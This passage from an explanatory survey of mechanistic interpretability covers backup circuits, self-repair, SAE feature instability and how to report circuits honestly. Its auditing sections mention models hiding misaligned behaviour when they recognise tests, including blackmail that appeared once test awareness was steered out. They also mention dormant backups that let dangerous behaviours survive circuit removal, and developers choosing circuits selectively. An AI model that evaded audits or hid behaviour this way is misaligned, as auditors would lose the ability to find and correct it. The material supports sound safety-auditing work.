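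McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed one layer's attention output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts by replacing it with output from other prompts. In one example, removing layer 18's attention output made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. They named this the hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely next word, but lower it less when the attention layer that promoted that word is removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

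McGrath and colleagues' model compensated for missing parts even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was an early guess at the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect self-repair on ordinary text in models of various sizes and families.

Suppose an auditor is examining a model in which a main pathway produces a dangerous behaviour of strength 4. A backup makes up any shortfall in the main pathway's output, and a third, irrelevant part always adds 0.

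| Removed | Main pathway | Backup | Irrelevant part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Irrelevant part | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Main pathway | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Main pathway and backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either pathway alone leaves the output at 4, so someone who sees only the output can't tell that anything has changed. In the intact model, the backup looks like the irrelevant part, since both have an activation of 0 and removing either has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove more generally that no score computed separately for each component in the intact model is guaranteed to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

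In measurements on GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. The backups looked relatively unimportant while the name movers were working. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also reproduced this pattern by removing whole groups of heads.

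### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the compensating parts were already working against the main signal, and that ablation only gives them less to oppose.

They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried much of the verdict. They varied the core's signal in steps rather than simply deleting it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 3, favours neither verdict. They define the dose λ as 1 at the original activation, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 at the activation from the opposite statement.

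They then measured how much other parts of the model supported the right verdict at each dose. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of a part r roughly followed a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ,

where own_r is what the part contributes at the midpoint and γ_r is its response to the core. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 when the signal is reversed. It seems to come to the rescue, but its response to the core is the same throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

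Of the 81 parts tested downstream of the core, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that some apparent backups are active all along. It doesn't show that all are, because in the four larger models the researchers selected parts that write words related to truth or falsity, and the line holds only over a limited range. A counterweight also doesn't fully explain why a behaviour survives. Once the core's signal is gone, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, so a correct verdict must depend on information from another route.

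Counterweights are easier for an auditor to find than dormant backups because they have an effect in the intact model. But they work against the dangerous behaviour, so an auditor looking for parts that promote it would miss them. The strength of a part's response also correlated with how closely its input weights match the core's output weights. An auditor might use that match to list candidates before removing anything, although it doesn't show whether a part opposes or supports the core.

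The dose scale also shows a problem with zero ablation. In the example with activations of 4 and 2, setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −3, which is three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement. This pushes the signal towards the opposite verdict instead of removing it.

### Naming the cause of one output

Suppose a model has given someone dangerous instructions, and an investigator has to say which part of the network was responsible. The investigator has to explain one output, but *Position* points out that circuit discovery usually measures the effect of an ablation over a set of prompts. If removing a circuit lowers the share of harmful answers from 60% to 20%, the circuit matters on average, but the model might still have given the answer under investigation without it.

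The investigator can rerun the model on the same prompt without the circuit, but a backup can make this test misleading. In the table above, removing the main pathway leaves the output at 4. An investigator who considered only whether the output changed would conclude that the main pathway caused nothing, even though it produced the entire output.

McGrath and colleagues raise this question of responsibility and suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help. In that theory, we can hold other parts of the system at the values they actually had. If we freeze the backup at 0 and then remove the main pathway, the output falls from 4 to 0, which identifies the main pathway as the cause. Gong and colleagues did much the same in GPT-2 Small. When they removed the name movers and froze the identified backups at their original outputs, the preference for the right name fell sharply.

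Freezing doesn't single out a cause when both pathways are active from the start, as in the system where A and B each copy the input. In that case, it is accurate to report that either pathway was sufficient. Such redundancy may be common in models that reason in writing before they answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work in which several pathways produced the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text.

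An investigator does not always need to determine which of two circuits is correct. If both circuits start from an instruction hidden in a web page the model read, then the instruction caused the output under either explanation. The investigator can check this by deleting the instruction and running the model again. However, the choice between circuits still matters for deciding which component to repair.

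### Declaring a problem absent or removed

To claim that a model can't do something, an auditor has to account for every pathway that would be sufficient for it. This requires a complete list of pathways more than a unique explanation, because the auditor doesn't need to know which one the model normally uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a deception circuit has been completely removed, when a backup pathway has since emerged.

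Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper search for auditors who already know the main pathway. For each other component, they compute

growth = (effect of removing it once the main pathway is gone) − (effect of removing it while the main pathway is present).

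If we measure effects by the change in output, the growth is 4 − 0 = 4 for the backup in the example above and 0 for the irrelevant part. In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. Removing three other heads did similar damage but did not expose the backups, so the search depends on starting from the right pathway.

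Even then, the search may not find everything. Adding the heads it ranked highest to the known circuit reduced the researchers' measure of incompleteness only from 0.47 to 0.24. The search also removes only one candidate at a time. If a model had two backups that could each replace the main pathway alone, removing either would have no effect while the other remained, and both would have a growth of 0.

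Auditors can at least say exactly what they examined. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting, for example, that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate each component's contribution to the output. This is more honest than claiming that no such circuit exists. But the scores usually come from the intact model, where dormant backup components contribute little, so the top 10% may exclude the components that matter.

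Audits can also fall short when auditors study a more interpretable substitute instead of the model itself. An SAE, for example, can reproduce a model's activations without computing them in the same way. Finding no deceptive mechanism in the substitute therefore doesn't show that the model has none. Barez and colleagues consider such a result far from a useful guarantee in safety-critical settings.

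Removing knowledge from a model raises the same difficulty. PISCES, a method that edits MLP weights using SAE features, lowered accuracy on the targeted concepts almost to chance and did less damage elsewhere than the methods its developers compared it with. However, Barez and colleagues warn that some prompts may retrieve the remaining knowledge without any sign that the removal failed.

A stronger test is to try to restore the knowledge. In one experiment, researchers filtered information about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, still resisted attempts to teach them the material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about it. This test doesn't require an explanation of the models' internals. It supports a claim about how much effort recovery takes, and decisions about release often depend on that.

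Planted problems can also show how much a negative result should lower an auditor's suspicion. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds 90% of planted goals and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. This calculation assumes that real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones. If the method would find only half of the real ones, the chance is still 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

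The survey describes a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms as the most suitable aim for anyone who wants to guarantee that the model has no harmful behaviour, but it reports that current tools are far from providing that understanding. It concludes that mechanistic interpretability should be one safeguard among several and not a guarantee by itself. That seems right for claims that a behaviour is absent, but an auditor needs less caution when reporting a problem that anyone can reproduce.

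### Four conclusions from one safety test

A single experiment can support one kind of claim and leave another open. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a vector for test awareness brought out misaligned behaviour.

The recorded answers are enough to show that the steered model misbehaved. The claim that the original model behaved well *because* it recognised the tests is causal, so it depends on ruling out the side effects of steering discussed earlier. Using the steered model's misbehaviour rate of roughly 8% to predict behaviour in real conversations requires evidence that the steered tests resemble those conversations.

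If the blackmail rate had stayed at 0%, Anthropic would have had only weak evidence that the model was not hiding misaligned behaviour, because a developer who tried only the vectors that failed to bring out the blackmail would have missed it.

### When the person explaining has an interest in the result

So far we have assumed that the auditor wants to find the truth. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the person providing the explanation has something to lose. Its main example is a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. If several explanations are equally defensible, the bank can choose the one that is hardest to challenge.

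Their argument concerned explanations of single decisions, mostly by feature attribution, which divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs. Suppose a loan score is the sum of points for income and points for postcode, and an applicant has 3 of each. SHAP, a popular attribution method, compares the applicant with a reference group. For a simple sum like this, it gives each input the applicant's points for that input minus the group's average.

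| Reference group | Average points (income, postcode) | Attribution to income | Attribution to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 6, 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Applicants with similar incomes | 3, 6 | 0 | −3 |

Both rows are correct calculations for the same decision. A bank that worries about accusations of discrimination by neighbourhood would prefer the first. It could also change the attribution method, its settings or the model itself. In one of the paper's experiments, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different attributions even where they agreed. Counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have reversed the decision, are not unique either. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs.

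Part of the argument also applies to circuits. A developer can influence which circuit they publish without faking a result. They can choose the prompts, the type of ablation and the search method, each of which can change the result, as earlier sections described. They could run a search twenty times and publish the circuit that looks most harmless. They could also adapt the overlap penalty that Chen and colleagues used to find alternative circuits, so that the search avoids a component they would rather not discuss.

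Circuits give the developer less freedom than attributions do. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no fact about which of two reasonable attributions is more correct. But a circuit predicts the effect of changing an activation, and an examiner with access to the weights can test that prediction. In the system where A and B each copy the input, a developer who reports only A can't hide B from an examiner who forces B to 1 when the input is 0. The danger is greatest when the developer chooses the tests as well as the circuit, or when the examiner can only send prompts to the model.

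Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the provider's explanation and test the system directly. For a loan model, the examiner could compare decisions across groups of applicants. This is also good advice for language models, as long as the behaviour shows up in testing. It is less helpful with a sleeper agent or a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. The examiner then has a reason to look inside the model, using explanations they have produced themselves.

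## Narrowing the set of explanations and reporting what remains

When rival explanations would lead to different decisions, a researcher can try to rule some of them out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using more varied interventions to address overdetermination and allowing a smaller class of explanations to address underspecification. Training small networks on more tasks also reduced the number of explanations, up to a point, but someone who has to explain an existing model can't retrain it.

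### What each remedy costs

More interventions help with overdetermination because they expose pathways that ordinary inputs leave hidden, as forcing node B to 1 did in the two-pathway system. They also require more experiments. With 1,000 prompts, there are 999,000 ordered pairs of different prompts, and a researcher could swap activations between the prompts of any pair at any place in the network, so in practice researchers test a sample. A wider range of interventions can separate more explanations, but scoring each explanation accurately then takes more data.

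Admitting fewer explanations reduces the computation needed for the search, but it may exclude the correct explanation. If every remaining explanation fits badly, that is a warning that the correct one may have been excluded, but there is no such warning when a wrong explanation fits perfectly, as the formality direction did. Restricting the class can also do harm when the problem is overdetermination. In the two-pathway system, admitting only the smallest circuits discards half of the mechanism.

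### Same data, different features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) narrow the set of explanations by assuming that each activation vector is a sum of a few features from a dictionary. If this assumption were enough to determine a unique set of features, an SAE retrained from different random starting weights should learn the same features, apart from their order.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using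 the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no match among the other eight, so a tenth SAE would probably contain roughly 10,000 new features.

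Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only one of these SAEs could easily miss a distinction that the other captures.

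Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to a training loss with many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. One of these optima could be better than all the others, so the experiment doesn't rule out a unique best dictionary. But a researcher with one trained SAE can't tell whether it is the best one.

### Are the features basic units?

The number of features in an SAE also affects which ones it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of features that don't divide into simpler ones. They tested the last two properties, mainly on SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

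To test completeness, they took single features from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had this information and now counts it twice. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding features without a close match tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Each larger SAE they compared, up to one with 12,288 features, also added new features.

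To test whether features divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, and words that start with E, among others. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the parts are far from a full account of the features. Still, this is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of such parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

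### Why a low loss does not fix the features

An SAE's training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. The reconstruction error alone does little to narrow down the features, because we can rotate them and undo the rotation when reconstructing the activations without changing the error. The penalty rules out most rotations, because rotating mixes the features, and mixed features usually have to be active more often.

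But the sparsity penalty favours the sparsest features, which may not be the ones the network uses. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation vector for a blue square is their sum, which has length √2, or about 1.4. The six-feature SAE needs two features with a strength of 1 each to represent it, while the nine-feature SAE needs one with a strength of about 1.4, so the penalty favours the nine-feature SAE.

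Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The larger one has the lower penalty whether the penalty counts the active features (1 against 2) or adds up their strengths (1.4 against 2), even if the network processes colour and shape separately. A user who wants to edit only the colour would then find no feature for it.

### Consistency as a goal

A 2025 position paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argues that researchers have given up on stable features too early. They propose to measure consistency by pairing the features of two dictionaries and averaging the similarities:

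consistency = (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|,

where n is the number of features and a′ᵢ is the partner of feature aᵢ in the pairing that gives the highest average. They trained several types of SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, three times each. The best was TopK, which keeps only the k most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero. It reached 0.80.

Common features were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. Features with similar vectors also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how well the descriptions of paired features agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar vectors scored 8.3 and those with the least similar scored 1.7.

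Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, found TopK less stable than an older type. Part of the difference comes from how stability was measured. An average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and about a sixth of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, used twice as many features and studied a different part of the model. Song and colleagues selected the settings for each type of SAE based on consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one.

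They also give a theorem on when the dictionary is unique. It requires that at most k features are active at once, that the reconstruction is perfect, and that no two different selections of k or fewer features add up to the same vector. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) violate the last condition for k = 2, because the vector (1, 1) could be the third feature alone or the sum of the other two. If the data also contain enough different combinations of features, any two dictionaries that meet the conditions are the same except for the order and scale of their features.

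The theorem explains why sparsity can help, but language models don't come close to meeting its conditions. SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. The theorem also requires k·C(d, k)² suitable examples, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features with only two active at once, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ examples, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

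Consistency isn't the same as correctness. In a synthetic test with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 features matched the true ones well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77), because they could use their spare features in different ways. An SAE that learns "blue square" every time is consistent but still wrong if the true features are "blue" and "square". Reusing the random seed also raises the consistency score. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so comparing those SAEs would not show how much the seed matters.

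Sometimes a group of features is reproducible even though the individual features are not. Suppose a model uses a plane in its activations to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Two SAEs might cover this same plane with different features, one with features that point towards Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the other with features that point between the days. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a large comparison across seeds, models and types of SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually, but reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. A researcher can then report the subspace without specifying the directions within it. However, features that matter little on average can still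 matter in an audit, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

### What next-word prediction determines

A different approach is to prove that certain data and assumptions leave only harmless differences. Some of these proofs concern the language model itself. Let h(x) be a model's final activation vector for a text x, and let u_w be the vector it uses to score the word w. The two determine the log-odds between any words w and v:

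log p(w given x) − log p(v given x) = h(x)·(u_w − u_v).

Suppose two models give every word the same probability after every text. Then h(x)·(u_w − u_v) must equal h′(x)·(u′_w − u′_v) for all texts and words, where the primes mark the second model. If the first model's final vector h(x) has n activations, and n of the differences u_w − u_v are linearly independent, then h(x) = M·h′(x), where the matrix M is the same for every text.

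Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published this result, called linear identifiability, in 2021. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues later extended the analysis to models that do not meet the condition on word differences.

Linear identifiability, like the affine equivalence described earlier, is enough for linear classifiers but not for steering a single concept, because M can mix concepts.

### Learning features from differences

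Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, get a stronger guarantee by training on pairs of texts. A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the activations for two texts and is trained to represent it with as few concept changes as possible. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three. The method doesn't require labels for the concepts or for which ones changed.

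The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. Different combinations of concept changes produce different changes in the activations. There can therefore be no more changing concepts than activations.
3. The changes cover every direction in the space of concepts, so no concept's change is a fixed combination of the others' changes.
4. For each concept, some pairs leave it unchanged, and between them these pairs change all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

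If the first three assumptions hold, perfect reconstruction recovers the concept changes up to an invertible mixture. If the fourth also holds and the average number of changes is limited to the true average, it recovers each concept separately, up to order and scale.

To see what the fourth assumption contributes, suppose the texts in each pair can differ in how French they are (c₁) and how formal they are (c₂). One candidate autoencoder has a feature for each concept, and another has the mixed features c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂. The table shows how many features change per pair.

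| How the texts in a pair differ | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| In language or formality, never both | 1 | 2 |
| In both, by unrelated amounts | 2 | 2 |
| In both, always by the same amount | 2 | 1 |

Sparsity selects the separate features only in the top row. It produces a tie in the middle row and selects the wrong answer in the bottom row. The data don't have to be as simple as in the top row. With five concepts, four could change in every pair, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays the same.

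Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. They measured how well the features matched known concept labels, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ only in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
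| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method has its clearest advantage on correlated concepts, where ordinary sparsity should, in theory, work poorly. On refusal, it is no better than the ordinary SAE. Some results also don't fit the idea that steering is accurate because the concepts have been identified. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more features than there were changing concepts, the match with the labels fell substantially, but steering became more accurate. They describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim that the method always beats SAEs.

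### Can anyone check the assumptions in a language model?

Some conditions for identifiability are easy to check. The condition on word differences for linear identifiability depends only on the model's weights, so a computer can test it directly. The other condition, that two models give exactly the same probabilities, is false for almost any two separately trained models.

The assumptions behind sparse shift autoencoders are harder to check. A researcher who writes the pairs and varies a few known concepts can easily verify that each concept sometimes stays the same. For pairs of ordinary texts, nobody knows the full list of concepts, so nobody can count them or check that each varies without the others. *Position*, whose first author is also Shruti Joshi, warns that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them. A few pairs in which only one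 of them changes would show that they vary separately, but the same question remains for every concept the researcher hasn't thought of.

Linearity can hold for only some concepts. A poor fit on new texts would be evidence against linearity, but a good fit doesn't show that the model has the concepts the theorem assumes. The sparsity limit is hard to choose because it should equal the average number of concepts that change, which is unknown outside constructed data.

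So researchers can sometimes show that one of the assumptions is false, but they can't show that all of them are true in a language model. The theorems are still useful for designing experiments. For example, they imply that a researcher who wants to separate refusal from an apologetic tone should collect refusals without apologies and apologies without refusals.

### Reporting several explanations

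When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. Suppose a search finds three circuits that pass the same test:

- {a, b, c}
- {a, b, d}
- {a, e, c}

The only component that all three circuits share is a. We can conclude that a is necessary for the behaviour only if the list is complete, because an unlisted circuit such as {b, d, e} might also pass. But we can already conclude that b is not necessary, because {a, e, c} passes without it. The same reasoning applies to c, d and e, and finding more circuits can't overturn these conclusions.

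Researchers can also test the list by removing components from the full network. If the list is complete, removing a should stop the behaviour. Removing b and c together should also stop it, since every circuit on the list contains at least one of them. Removing d and e should not, because {a, b, c} would remain. If the behaviour continues without a, the list is missing a pathway that produces it.

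Repeated searches give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next search returns a new circuit is the share of searches so far whose result has appeared exactly once. Suppose 20 searches return {a, b, c} twelve times, {a, b, d} seven times and {a, e, c} once. The chance of a new circuit on the next search is then about 1/20, or 5%. If all 20 searches return different circuits, the estimate is 100%, and the list is still far from complete. The estimate covers only circuits that this search method can find.

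The same approach works for features. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable SAE features are across seeds and describe the features as one valid approximate decomposition.

### Confidence sets

Scores come from a sample of tests, so small differences between explanations' scores may be due to chance. A confidence set contains every explanation that the data do not reject. A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure that would include the best admissible explanation in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

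Suppose a researcher tests three explanations on the same 400 activation swaps. Explanation A predicts 372 outcomes correctly, B predicts 364 and C predicts 320. Only the swaps for which two explanations predict different outcomes can distinguish between them.

| Comparison | Only A is right | Only the rival is right | Difference | Standard error if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 16 | 8 | √40 ≈ 6.3 |
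| A and C | 66 | 14 | 52 | √80 ≈ 8.9 |

As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The researcher can reject C but not B, and should report both A and B. With many candidates, the threshold must be stricter, because some will look better or worse by luck.

With ten times as many swaps and the same proportions, the difference between A and B would be 80 and the standard error 20, so the researcher could reject B as well. But if A and B made the same prediction for every possible swap, more swaps would not help, and the researcher would need a different kind of intervention.

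Bayesian methods behave the same way. They start with a probability for each explanation and update it as data arrive. If A and B predict all the data equally well, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, so any final preference for A was already in the starting probabilities. Neither approach can return an explanation that the researcher did not include among the candidates.

### Comparing the result with a randomised network

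A confidence set can consist entirely of bad explanations if the test is too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

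For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a copy with random weights. The researcher applies the whole method to the copy, including any search or training, and compares the scores. If r of B randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose an explanation has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.93 in the trained model. If 20 randomised networks all score lower, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them reaches 0.95, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the gap also matters, since a score of 0.93 is much less impressive if random networks typically score 0.90 than if they score 0.50.

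Researchers can also make narrower comparisons. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels shows how well the method can fit meaningless labels, and testing a partly trained version of the model shows whether the explanation appears when the model learns the task. Several of these controls need at most one run of the model, and researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate the uncertainty.

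*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar. Passing it can show that an explanation depends on something the model learned, but two incompatible explanations can both pass. The comparison is still worth making because SAEs have yielded apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

### What papers claim and what they assume

Two audits have looked at how well researchers report these limits. *Position*'s pilot study of 186 claims also describes how claims come to sound stronger than their evidence. Researchers reported activation patching results with phrases such as "the circuit", which imply that there is only one. They also described information that a classifier could read from activations with verbs that imply the model uses that information. The main annotator's average confidence rating was 4.0 for claims with the largest gaps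 between claim and evidence, and 4.9 for claims without a gap. But agreement between annotators about confidence was close to chance, so this pattern is weak evidence.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), the source of the assumptions given earlier for activation patching and SAEs, Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions they rely on. One coder first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so partly.

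Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions. They also counted 19 to 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The figure of 0 out of 30 is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper stated its assumptions at all (kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

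The two audits show that the problem occurs in prominent papers and that readers often have to guess which assumptions a claim depends on. Neither audit used a random sample, so they don't show how common the problem is in the field.

Lin and Liu propose that researchers who make a causal claim in a paper should identify it as causal in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they should list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. The test is probably the most valuable part of the proposal because it is harder to fake than a list of caveats.

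In the example with three circuits, the researcher could report that each circuit passes the test, that 20 searches found no others, and that none of 20 randomised networks contained a circuit that passed. The researcher would add that components *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* are each dispensable, and that *a* is necessary if the list of circuits is complete. In that case, removing *a* from the full network should stop the behaviour, so the report would also include the result of removing it.
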